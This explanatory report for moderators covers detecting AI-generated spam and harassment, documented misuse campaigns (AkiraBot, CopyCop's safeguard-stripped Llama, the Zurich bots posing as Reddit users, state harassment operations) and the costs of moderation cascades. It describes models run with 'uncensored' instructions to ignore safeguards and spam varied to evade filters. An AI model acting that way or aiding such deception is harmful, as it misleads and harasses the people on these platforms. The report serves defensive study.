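| Human-written, Yelp hotel reviews | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4 |
| Human-written, Chinese question site | 99.9% | 69.6% | 30.3 |

Precision nearly doubled on the Qwen2 reviews, a larger relative gain than "44%" suggests. But a platform should generally expect a gain far below 44%, because the best other method on those reviews was a basic program that read only the text, and the gain on the other two sets of model-written spam was about 13 or 14 points.

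The model-written spam was also simulated. Liu and colleagues added about 2,500 fake reviews from each model to about 87,000 genuine Amazon reviews from 2022. The fake reviews were posted as if spammers had taken over real accounts, with each account giving a product two five-star reviews within five days of the product's first genuine review. FraudSquad connects reviews that share an author, and reviews of the same product that share a star rating or a month. Real spammers might leave fewer of these connections. On Yelp data containing real spam, labeled by Yelp's own filter, Yelp had accepted about two-thirds of the reviews that FraudSquad flagged.

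FraudSquad still depends partly on wording, because it combines the connections with a language model's representation of each review. The text alone gave reasonably good results, and adding the connections improved them on every dataset, especially on human-written spam. Training needed labels for only 1% of the reviews on most datasets, so a moderator with a few hundred confirmed examples might be able to train something similar, if their platform has enough posts for patterns to appear.

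*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) detects fake reviewer profiles by combining their text with the connections between accounts and the time between successive events, which can reveal bursts of activity. The system's average F1 score was 87% across four datasets and five types of attack. On the one type of the five in which language models run the fake profiles, it beat the best text-only method by about 11 points.

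These methods were designed for shops, where many accounts review the same products. A forum would have to use other connections, such as replies to the same person. If the 200 accounts in the earlier example are new and all reply to the journalist within an hour, they could belong to one harasser or to real readers who followed a link from a newspaper. Text and timing may look much the same either way, so the forum would do better to slow the replies and have someone check a few accounts than to ban all 200.

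## What models spammers and harassers actually use

A moderator who checks a few of those 200 accounts usually can't tell which model wrote their replies, or whether a model wrote them. Most of what people know about the models behind spam and harassment comes from companies such as OpenAI, which can read their customers' prompts, from security researchers, who sometimes find a spammer's files, and from some operators who accidentally reveal which model they use.

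Most known cases involve closed models, usually OpenAI's. These cases are weak evidence of how often abusers use open-weight models, because the developers of those models have no logs of their use.

### The documented cases

Companies investigated most of these cases. *AkiraBot* (2025), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a spam bot. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) examines a Russian network of fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT, and its *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another.

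University researchers documented the other two. Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024) describes fox8, a network of fake accounts on Twitter. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the University of Zurich team's own undisclosed experiment on Reddit.

| Case (year it became public) | Posts and scale | Model | How it came to light | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
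| fox8 (2023) | 1,140 Twitter accounts promoting suspicious websites | Apparently ChatGPT (closed) | Some accounts posted the chatbot's refusals | Not measured |
| AkiraBot (2025) | Advertisements to more than 80,000 websites | GPT-4o mini (closed) | The bot's files and logs | Messages arrived; sales unknown |
| Zurich experiment (2025) | Comments on 1,061 Reddit posts | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed), Llama 3.1 405B (open) | The researchers planned to disclose it, and the forum's moderators publicised it | 9% to 18% of comments changed someone's view, against 3% for people's |
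| CopyCop (2025) | Articles on more than 300 fake websites | Probably Llama 3 without safeguards (open) | Chatbot text left in articles, and an operator's remarks | Some stories spread widely; effect of the bulk articles unknown |
| "Trolling Stone" (2026) | Comments and articles defending an alleged cult leader | ChatGPT (closed) | OpenAI's investigation | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post |
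| "No Bell" (2026) | Pro-Russian articles and posts aimed at Africa | ChatGPT (closed) | A lead from Meta | Few followers, but news sites ran the articles |
| "Fish Food" (2026) | Batches of pro-Russian comments on X and Telegram | ChatGPT (closed) | OpenAI's investigation | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" (2026) | More than 50,000 posts by one unit, by its own count | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 (open), unconfirmed | A participant's ChatGPT prompts | Little engagement with most posts; some targets reportedly gave up |
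| "Tech and Tariffs" (2026) | Bulk comments on US policy and about Chinese dissidents | ChatGPT (closed) | OpenAI's investigation | Little or no engagement |

### Spam and propaganda from closed models

AkiraBot advertised search engine optimisation, a service that promises to move a website up in search results. It sent messages through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. For each site, the bot gave some of the site's text to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, with a template and a request for a marketing message. Each message briefly described the business, as if a person had visited the site. SentinelLABS thinks the variation between messages probably helped the bot get past spam filters.

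The bot's logs from January 2025 list more than 80,000 sites that received a message and about 11,000 where the attempt failed. Across all the logs, the bot targeted more than 420,000 sites. The logs don't show whether any business bought the service.

As in the made-up casino example, the request looked like ordinary marketing. The bot's author put much more effort into getting past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out, than into the writing.

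The oldest files date from September 2024, so the campaign apparently used OpenAI's service for at least four months. OpenAI disabled the bot's access key after SentinelLABS shared its research. With a downloaded model, the spammer would have avoided that interruption, though they could perhaps have opened another account.

Two years earlier, the operators of the fox8 network had apparently also used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found it because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Software for detecting machine-written text couldn't distinguish the accounts from real people, but the way they shared and replied to one another's posts exposed them.

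In the "Fish Food" case, people linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for one from an account with over 600,000 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but they fit the argument that propagandists depend more on accounts with an audience than on text.

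The operators of "Trolling Stone" wrote comments in Argentinian Spanish that defended a Russian man arrested in Argentina. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Some of their prompts asked for text that met Meta's guidelines, so a moderator who checked each comment against those rules might have found nothing wrong, even though the accounts were posing as unconnected members of the public.

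"Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" did better with news sites than with social media. Some regional outlets in Argentina published articles from "Trolling Stone", and several African news sites ran articles from "No Bell" under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. Forum moderators can't do much about this, except perhaps be somewhat cautious about links to unfamiliar news sites.

More recent cases still involve closed models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

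### How investigators tied CopyCop to Llama

The CopyCop network publishes on websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The network uses a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets, often with a pro-Russian slant. These articles make a site look active until the network uses it to publish a fabricated story.

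Recorded Future inferred the model from several clues:

1. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU helped pay for servers on which Dougan ran his own language models.
2. Some articles still contained remarks from the chatbot. In one, it gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
3. At an event in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
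4. A French television interview showed a script on his screen that runs models locally.
5. Recorded Future then looked for uncensored Llama models whose knowledge ended at about the right time, and named the two most popular.

The first four clues are good evidence that CopyCop runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The fifth is much weaker. The models Recorded Future considered have a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, and chatbots often give the wrong date for their own cutoff. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others, and says only that the network is "likely" using one of the two.

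Dougan's remarks suggest why someone might choose an open model. He wanted a model that would promote the Russian view, and he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to tune it on. OpenAI also offers tuning but could ban him for this use.

The choice also had drawbacks. One published article includes a chatbot message saying that the text it had to rewrite was unclear. Recorded Future thinks that removing the safeguards made the model worse at following instructions, which would fit the *TamperBench* finding that some tampering reduces a model's general ability. A more capable closed model might have made fewer such mistakes, which help investigators find the network.

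Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks. It attributes that impact to fabricated stories, some with faked videos, that sympathetic influencers share. The articles that Llama rewrites are mostly filler. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or received any mention on social media. CopyCop is therefore a well-supported case of propagandists using an open-weight model, but weak evidence that the model helped them persuade anyone.

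Criminals who sell unrestricted chatbots use both open-weight and closed models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites research on 212 cases of malicious services, which ran on eight models, some of them uncensored. These services mainly produce scam emails and malicious code. Some versions of WormGPT, an unrestricted chatbot, use the open-weight Mixtral and others use xAI's closed Grok, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025). A researcher told the outlet that xAI could in theory recognise the Grok versions and cut them off, though their sellers might come back. Mixtral's developer can't cut off sellers who host their own copy of the model.

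### Harassment of named people

The most detailed account of harassment involving AI comes from a single ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards, but ChatGPT refused. The user's plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

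About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts on X, YouTube and other sites that matched the report and didn't appear to come from its models. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but ChatGPT had refused to help with planning, which people can do without a model, and nobody has established what wrote the posts.

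According to the user's other reports, teams in one Chinese province had tried two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it competes with the makers of both models, which is a reason for some caution. But it had exposed earlier users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write scam emails.

The operations mostly failed as propaganda. Each YouTube video attacking Takaichi that OpenAI found had fewer than 10 views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

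The operators may have done more damage through harassment, which doesn't need an audience. According to the user, they posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostor accounts instead. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the false reports caused the restriction. The user also described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or stopped posting.

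This tactic turns the platform's moderation against the victim. A classifier that evaluated each post separately might well flag Hui's angry replies, and the reports would seem to confirm that decision. To recognize the tactic, a moderator would have to read the whole exchange and notice that the reports came from connected accounts. An open-weight model could process the exchange as easily as a closed one if the platform included the earlier posts.

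The operators also took the campaign to smaller platforms. The user said they had created Bluesky accounts in the names of well-known dissidents before the dissidents could join. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on December 5, 2024.

Most of this work depended more on people than on a model. The user mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics, including forged court documents and posters near the homes of critics' relatives. Some of the tactics predate widespread use of open-weight models. In August 2023, for example, someone spread fake obituaries of a living dissident, which matches what the user described. Language models may have reduced the labor involved, but OpenAI's report contains no comparison that would show by how much.

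Closed models have also written such material. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, people probably based in China asked ChatGPT for large batches of short, casual comments. Some comments harassed Chinese dissidents, and others repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish money and public opinion. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for groups that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI banned the operators, but evidently only after its model had written at least some of the comments. GPT-5 produced no hate speech in the NATO centre's tests, but good laboratory results don't guarantee that a closed model will refuse bulk requests for mildly hostile comments.

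All the harassment cases described here involve people who appear to work for a state. Threat-intelligence teams are unlikely to take an interest in an ex-partner or schoolmate who torments one person with a model on a home computer. Small forums may see this kind of harassment most often, but none of these cases shows which models such people use.

### The Reddit experiment

The Zurich experiment used closed and open models together. It ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million people where users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users whose minds change award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

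The team's program wrote 16 possible comments for each post and used another language model to choose the best. After a researcher checked the comment, the program posted it from an account that posed as an ordinary member. Some comments drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o tuned on past comments that had won deltas.

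| Comments | Share that won a delta |
| --- | --- |
| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| Based on the post and a guessed profile of its author | 18% |
| From GPT-4o tuned on the community's successful comments | 9% |
| Written by people | 3% |

The comparison with people probably favors the models. The human figure covers all direct replies to a post, including careless ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The team also discarded posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. The comment total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on the deleted posts.

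GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B wrote the first two kinds of comment, but *Can AI Change Your View?* doesn't give results for each model, so it can't show whether Llama was as persuasive as the closed models. Llama 3.1 405B is much too large for an ordinary computer, so few harassers could have run it at home.

One of the main fears about open weights is that abusers will tune a model on a community's posts. In this study the tuned model was closed, and it convinced fewer people than the untuned ones. It may have sounded more like a regular member, but the study didn't measure that.

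The researchers report that no user suggested the comments came from AI, although the accounts earned more than 10,000 Reddit reputation points. The experiment used two companies' closed models for four months, and neither company seems to have stopped it. Even a provider that can see every prompt may have no way of knowing that the replies will appear on Reddit under invented identities.

After the experiment became public in April 2025, the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

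### What platforms and moderators see

Platforms see the posts but seldom learn what produced them. Digg, once a popular link-sharing site, opened a new version to the public on January 14, 2026 and closed it two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). Spammers hoping to exploit Digg's standing with search engines had arrived within hours of the launch. The company banned thousands of accounts and bought outside tools, but still couldn't be sure that votes and comments came from people.

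Bots were only part of the reason Digg closed. According to TechSpot (2026), Mezzell also said that the company had failed to find a product people wanted enough and had underestimated how strongly established sites such as Reddit hold on to their users. A struggling company also has some reason to emphasise a cause outside its control. Digg hasn't said which models the bots used, though this hardly matters for fake votes, which a simple script can cast. Digg has since returned as a site that collects AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

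Blog owners describe spam that responds to what they wrote. In an example from the blog shkspr.mobi, three comments appeared to be a conversation about apps that share people's locations. The first and third discussed privacy sensibly, while the second advertised a website by comparing location sharing to checking promotions there. The owner wasn't suspicious of the first comment, because it looked like an ordinary reaction from social media.

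A person could have written that exchange, but the spammer would have had to pay someone to read the blog post first. A model does both for almost nothing. The work shifts to the blog's owner, who has to read each plausible comment to the end to look for the advertisement. This is true whether the spammer uses GPT-4o mini or a downloaded model.

In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), who researches online communities and helps moderate AskHistorians, describes a different burden. AskHistorians is a Reddit community where experts answer history questions in depth. Reddit shows popular comments to more people, and early comments have longer to gather votes, which lets a quick chatbot answer gain an audience while a historian is still writing. The moderators remove such answers, so they now have to judge whether a person wrote an answer as well as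 whether it is right.

Gilbert says that the AskHistorians team has banned real people it mistook for bots. Members also accuse one another, and the accused are often genuine experts, in one case a famous historian. People who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often, and some leave. On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, nobody seems to have suspected the accounts that were automated. People seem to be poor at detecting AI text, and their suspicions can penalise some of the same groups that classifiers do.

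Gilbert cites an estimate that AI generates about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, but as much as 40% on LinkedIn. She credits volunteer moderators with part of the difference. The estimate comes from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, and such software makes mistakes. The estimate also covers all AI-generated text, most of which probably isn't abuse. Members who paste in chatbot answers to look knowledgeable aren't spammers, though moderators still have to deal with them.

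### Servers left open to strangers

The best attempt to count open-weight models in use is *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, which searched the internet for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. Ollama is a free program for running such models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach the model, but some owners, perhaps by accident, leave it open to anyone.

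The researchers found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and 36% were observed only once. About 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. In a separate count, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 servers, 1,500 of which answered its test questions. So a spammer could use far fewer than 175,108 servers on any given day.

The share of servers set up for abuse is hard to determine. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because the researchers could see the instructions on only some servers. According to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management, they could see the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm.

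If all the models with hidden instructions were harmless, about 2% of the total would be set up in a way that could enable harm. If they resembled the models with visible instructions, the share would be 7.5%. Harm here includes hacking, scams, stolen data and violent content as well as hate speech and harassment, so the share relevant to a forum is smaller.

These figures describe how people set up their servers, but the researchers didn't observe what anyone used the servers for. Some people remove a model's restrictions to write fiction. The scan could also miss harassers, because a careful one has no reason to leave a server open to strangers, and the scan couldn't detect a model on a private laptop.

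Spammers who find an exposed server can also generate text on it while the owner pays for the electricity. The most common models on these servers belong to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, and many are small. Small models can write a spam comment, as the earlier laboratory tests suggest, but may struggle to keep up a long deception.

### Why open-weight cases rarely come to light

Eight of the nine cases in the first table involve OpenAI's models in some way, but OpenAI itself published five of those eight. It has investigators, can ban customers, and has issued reports on misuse for more than two years. It also has logs of what its customers write, which the developer of an open-weight model does not.

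Investigators learned about open-weight models in three cases, each time because someone revealed their use. CopyCop's operators left chatbot text in their articles, and Dougan talked about his methods. The Chinese user described local models to ChatGPT, a closed service whose owner could read the prompts. The Zurich team named its models in its own paper. Nobody identified an open-weight model from posts on a platform. An operator who ran a model privately, checked its output and kept quiet would probably not appear in any table.

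Researchers can't tell from known cases whether campaigns use open models as often as closed ones, because nobody knows what share of either kind gets exposed. Suppose the public has heard of 20 campaigns that used closed models and 2 that used open ones. There could be 100 campaigns of each kind, with investigators exposing one in five of those using closed models and one in fifty of those using open ones. Or there could be 100 campaigns using closed models and only 10 using open ones, with investigators exposing one in five of both.

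The shortage of known open-weight cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare, and it isn't evidence that they are common. AkiraBot's author didn't need an open model, and neither did the people behind most ChatGPT campaigns, at least until OpenAI banned them. Abusers may also use several models for different tasks, as the "No Bell" operator did by asking ChatGPT to write instructions for Google's Gemini. A count of campaigns by model would then be misleading even if investigators exposed every campaign.

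OpenAI also misses cases. Outside researchers discovered AkiraBot, and the Zurich team used GPT-4o for four months. The number of known closed-model cases is therefore also too low, though probably by less than the number of known open-model cases.

A better estimate would have to start with the posts. A platform could take a random sample of confirmed spam and harassment, ask providers of closed models to search their logs for matching text, and publish the share that matched. OpenAI already does the reverse, matching text in its logs to posts on X and Telegram. The unmatched posts would include human writing, text from open-weight models, text from closed models whose providers didn't take part, and text that someone had edited. Their share would be an upper limit on the share written with open-weight models, and nobody has such a limit now.

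## What small platforms can afford to run and review

A platform can work out the cost of moderating a post without knowing which model wrote it. Running a model to check posts is now cheap for most small platforms, and often free. Human review costs much more, and the amount a platform needs depends mainly on how common violations are and how often the model flags acceptable posts.

### A million posts a day

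Suppose a social app receives 1,000,000 posts a day and 10,000 of them (1%) break its rules. Its automatic check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both within the range that open and closed models reached on Bluesky posts in the Duke test.

The check catches 9,000 of the bad posts and misses 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, which is 49,500. The moderators get 58,500 flags a day, and only 15% of them are correct. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes 325 hours a day, or 41 people working eight hours without a break.

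Perfect sensitivity would add 1,000 flags and more than five hours of review, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would cut false flags to 9,900 and total review time to 105 hours. Twenty seconds per flag is also optimistic for harassment, which reviewers often can't judge without reading the whole exchange. At a minute per flag, the original 325 hours would become 975.

### Adding a stronger model

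The app could instead build a cascade, in which a stronger model checks only the 58,500 flagged posts and people see only what both models flag. Suppose the stronger model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's:

| | First model alone | Both models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 8,550 |
| False flags | 49,500 | 1,485 |
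| Precision | 15% | 85% |
| Review time per day | 325 hours | 56 hours |
| Violations left up | 1,000 | 1,450 |

The stronger model saves 269 hours a day but leaves up 450 more violations. The remaining 56 hours are still full-time work for seven people, so an app with two moderators would have to act on many of the flags automatically. If it removed every post that both models flagged, it would wrongly remove 1,485 acceptable posts a day, or about one in 670. Someone who posts ten times a day would lose an acceptable post roughly every two months. Hiding the flagged posts behind an extra click, as Bluesky does with some replies, would make those mistakes less harmful.

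Assuming independent mistakes is probably too generous, since classifiers often share weaknesses. If the stronger model repeated 30% of the first model's false flags instead of 3%, moderators would get 23,400 flags and need 130 hours to review them. That is more than twice the earlier estimate but still well under half of 325 hours.

A cascade also can't recover violations that the first model misses, so it makes sense to set that model's threshold low. Suppose a lower threshold raises its sensitivity to 97% and reduces its specificity to 85%. It would then pass 158,200 posts to the stronger model, which would pass 13,670 to human reviewers. Review would take 76 hours a day instead of 56, and 785 violations would stay up instead of 1,450.

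### When violations are rarer

All these figures assume that 1% of posts break the rules. In the sample of 4,339,221 Bluesky posts that Chou and colleagues collected, the company's moderators had labeled 202 as intolerant, 33 as threats and 26 as rude. That is 261 posts, or about one in 16,600.

At that rate, the app's million posts would contain only 60 violations. The first model would catch 54 of them but also flag about 50,000 acceptable posts, so a reviewer would spend about five hours finding each violation. Adding the stronger model would cut the flags to about 1,550, of which 51 would be correct. A single model would need a specificity of about 99.995% for half its flags to be correct.

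Small tests can't show whether a model is that accurate. A model that made no mistakes on 800 acceptable posts could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false flags a day in this app. A platform with few violations should therefore run a model on tens of thousands of its own posts and count the flags before relying on it.

However, the Bluesky rate is too low to use as an estimate of all violations. Moderators mainly label posts that users report or software flags, and they may remove the worst posts instead of labeling them. The sample was also limited to plain English posts that weren't replies, which seems to matter a lot. It covered 4% of accounts, so its 26 rude posts scale up to about 650 across the network, yet Bluesky's moderators applied the "rude" label about 295,000 times in 2025 alone. Most of those labels were presumably on replies and other posts the sample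 excluded.

If the true violation rate were 1%, Bluesky's moderators would be labeling only one violation in 166. That seems unlikely for plain text posts but less so for replies. A platform can estimate its own rate by having someone read 1,000 random posts, which takes less than six hours at 20 seconds each. If the reader finds no violations, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and the platform may be better off relying on user reports than on a model that checks every post.

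### Choosing which posts get a second check

Ponak and colleagues wrote their October 2026 guide to open safety models for ROOST and Musubi, the company that makes PolicyLM. It recommends comparing models on four things: accuracy on the platform's own policy, cost at the platform's scale, speed, and how easily the platform can steer the model when the policy changes. It also covers how to set thresholds and when to use a cascade or a single model. Ponak and colleagues also describe how people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter blocked four letters in the town's name.

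Live chat messages need to be checked before they appear, which favours a decision model such as PolicyLM. A forum post can wait several seconds for a slower model to reason about it. On a forum with 30 posts a day, a volunteer probably reads everything anyway, so a cascade would add work without saving any.

A cascade needs a rule for choosing which posts the larger model checks. The obvious rule is to pass on posts that the small model classifies with low confidence. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a better method, using two open-weight versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It counts an example as hard only if the small model gets it wrong and the large one gets it right. It then trains a small program, called a router, to predict which examples are hard, using internal calculations that the small model has to do anyway.

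The router identified hard examples with an average F1 score of 50%, compared with 35% for the uncertainty-based rule. A small model's uncertainty shows where it might be wrong, but not whether the larger model would do better. Passing a post to the larger model wastes computing power if both models would misjudge it.

| | Small model | Large model | SafeRoute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average F1 on six tests | 67% | 75% | 75% |
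| F1 on ToxicChat | 31% | 49% | 50% |
| Time to check ToxicChat's 5,083 messages | 33 seconds | 149 seconds | 75 seconds |

SafeRoute was about as accurate as the large model alone and took half the time on ToxicChat. It sent about 20% of the examples to the large model. On one of the tests, a perfect router would have sent only 5% and reached an F1 of 81%, compared with 71% for the large model alone. A perfect router can score higher than the large model because each model gets some examples right that the other gets wrong.

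The tests use messages to chatbots and chatbots' replies, not forum posts. Violations are also far more common in the tests than on most forums, so a forum would probably send a smaller share of its posts to the large model.

Lee and colleagues also had to rerun all their experiments after someone pointed out a bug in their code. The code sometimes added the word "None" as a chatbot's reply and had the small model judge that instead of the user's message, which affected much of the router's training data. The main conclusions held up, but a volunteer who connects a downloaded model to a forum could make a similar mistake and never find out. With a closed moderation service, the provider handles the formatting.

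Cascades aren't always the most efficient design. *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that a router that picks a model before either has run beat the best cascade on four of five datasets. A cascade always runs the cheap model, even when it also needs the expensive one. That extra cost matters less in moderation, where the cheap model costs very little and settles most posts by itself. The same paper found that long fixed chains of models did worse than the best pairs, so a small platform has little reason to build a cascade with more than two models.

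### DoorDash's cascade

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, is far from small, but it has described its cascade in unusual detail. Pereira (2025), in *SafeChat*, explains how the company checks chat messages between customers and couriers before delivering them. At first it used three models:

1. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages.
2. A fast, cheap language model checked the rest. After this step, only 0.2% of all messages were still in doubt.
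3. A slower and more precise model scored those from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples and used them to train its own small model. That model replaced the first two steps and now handles 99.8% of messages by itself, according to Pereira's 2025 article.

In a 2026 conference talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira instead said that fewer than 10% of messages reach the language model. DoorDash handles over 4 million messages a day, so 0.2% would be about 8,000 and 10% would be 400,000. The 10% figure may be only a rough upper limit. Checking every message with a language model would have taken 2 to 10 seconds per message, which is too slow for chat, and Pereira said it would have cost too much.

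The scores let DoorDash match its response to how serious a message is. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, blocks an insult, and blocks a threat while offering the recipient a free cancellation. Pereira advises against asking a language model whether a message is safe or unsafe, because people disagree about what counts as safe. A forum could also respond according to severity, hiding rude replies but sending threats straight to a moderator.

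DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents have fallen by about half since the launch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The figure is still unusual because it measures actual incidents rather than a model's test scores.

The DoorDash case is better evidence for cascades than for open weights. The company hasn't said whether its small model started from an open-weight one, and its first cascade began with an outside company's free service. Few small platforms could collect 10 million examples, but they could copy DoorDash's preparation. The company spent a couple of months measuring how much of its chat was unsafe (a small single-digit percentage) before it built anything. Its staff now test new checks on about 1,000 past examples, because reviewers became careless when they had to label more.

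### What the models cost

A policy-reading model has to process the platform's rules along with each post. Suppose the two together average 600 tokens. The app's million posts then come to 600 million tokens a day. Zentropi published hosted prices per million tokens for six models in November 2026, which give these costs for the app and for a forum with 1,000 posts a week:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens | App, per day | Forum, per year |
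| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPE-B-S1 | Open | $0.01 | $6 | $0.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | $0.03 | $18 | $0.94 |
| Jev | Closed | $0.042 | $25 | $1.31 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open | $0.18 | $108 | $5.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | $2.50 | $1,500 | $78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $5.00 | $3,000 | $156 |

Price is hardly a reason for the forum to choose an open model, since even Claude Opus 4.6 would cost it about $3 a week. For the app, however, GPT-5.4 would cost about $45,000 a month, compared with about $180 for CoPE-B-S1.

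The difference in cost between open and closed models is smaller than it looks in the table, however. Zentropi chose the models and sells one of them, and the two expensive ones are large general models. Jev is closed and costs the app only $25 a day. OpenAI's Moderation API is also closed and is free, though it doesn't apply a platform's own policy. Cheap checks seem to come mainly from small models and decision models. Open weights help less directly, because any hosting company can offer an open model and the app can switch hosts if one raises its price.

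The prices also seem to cover only the text a model reads. Providers charge for any reasoning a model writes before answering, usually at a higher rate. The *Edge content moderation* page on the comparison site LLM Switchboard lists gpt-oss-20b at $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. At 300 tokens of reasoning per post, the app would pay $42 a day for reading and $90 for writing.

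A cascade would cost about $94 a day instead of $1,500. Running CoPE-B-S1 on every post would cost $6, and sending the 58,500 flagged posts to GPT-5.4 would add about $88.

Even that is much less than the cost of human reviewers. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, 56 hours of review a day would cost about $840, and 325 hours almost $4,900. If a more expensive model substantially reduced false flags, the savings on review would cover its extra cost.

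### Running the model on one's own hardware

A million posts a day is about 12 posts a second on average, and more at busy times. At Willner's figure of under 200 milliseconds per post, a consumer graphics card running the original CoPE would process at least 432,000 posts a day. The app would need about three cards, or fewer if it handled posts in batches. A data centre card is much faster. On the one Lee and colleagues used, the larger Llama Guard checked 34 messages a second, or almost 3 million a day.

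Some newer models need more memory than their speed suggests. CoPE-B-A4B has 25 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for any given post, according to ROOST. The graphics card still has to hold all 25 billion, which take up 25 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The consumer card in the Duke test has 24 gigabytes, so a forum using that card would have to compress the model further, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

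A hosting company will process the app's posts for $6 a day, so saving money is a poor reason to buy graphics cards. Privacy and independence from a supplier are better reasons. A forum with 1,000 posts a week could process them overnight on a slow computer if moderation can wait until morning.

Writing and testing the rules takes more of a small team's time. ROOST says most small platforms have no library of tested policies to give a policy-reading model. It hosts free policy packs that others have contributed, including teen safety policies from OpenAI and one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. It warns that not every pack will work with every model. ROOST also says builders lack reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, so each forum has to run its own tests.

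### When an abuser adds 100,000 posts

Now suppose someone uses a language model to send the app 100,000 abusive posts a day. This would be a severe attack, since AkiraBot's messages reached only about 80,000 websites over several months. Suppose also that the first model catches 70% of these posts instead of 90%, because varied, machine-written text is harder to recognise, while the stronger model still catches 95% of what it receives:

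| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations posted | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Missed by the first model | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| Missed by either model | 1,450 | 34,950 |
| Flags for people to review | 10,035 | 76,535 |
| Review time per day | 56 hours | 425 hours |
| Precision | 85% | 98% |

Members now see about 24 times as many violations, mostly because of the first model's lower sensitivity rather than the higher volume. If it had caught 90% of the new posts too, it would have missed 11,000 instead of 31,000.

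The abuser could generate all 100,000 posts with gpt-oss-20b for about $3.20 at the listed prices, assuming each post needs 200 tokens of instructions and is 60 tokens long. If they ran the model on their own computer, they would pay only for electricity.

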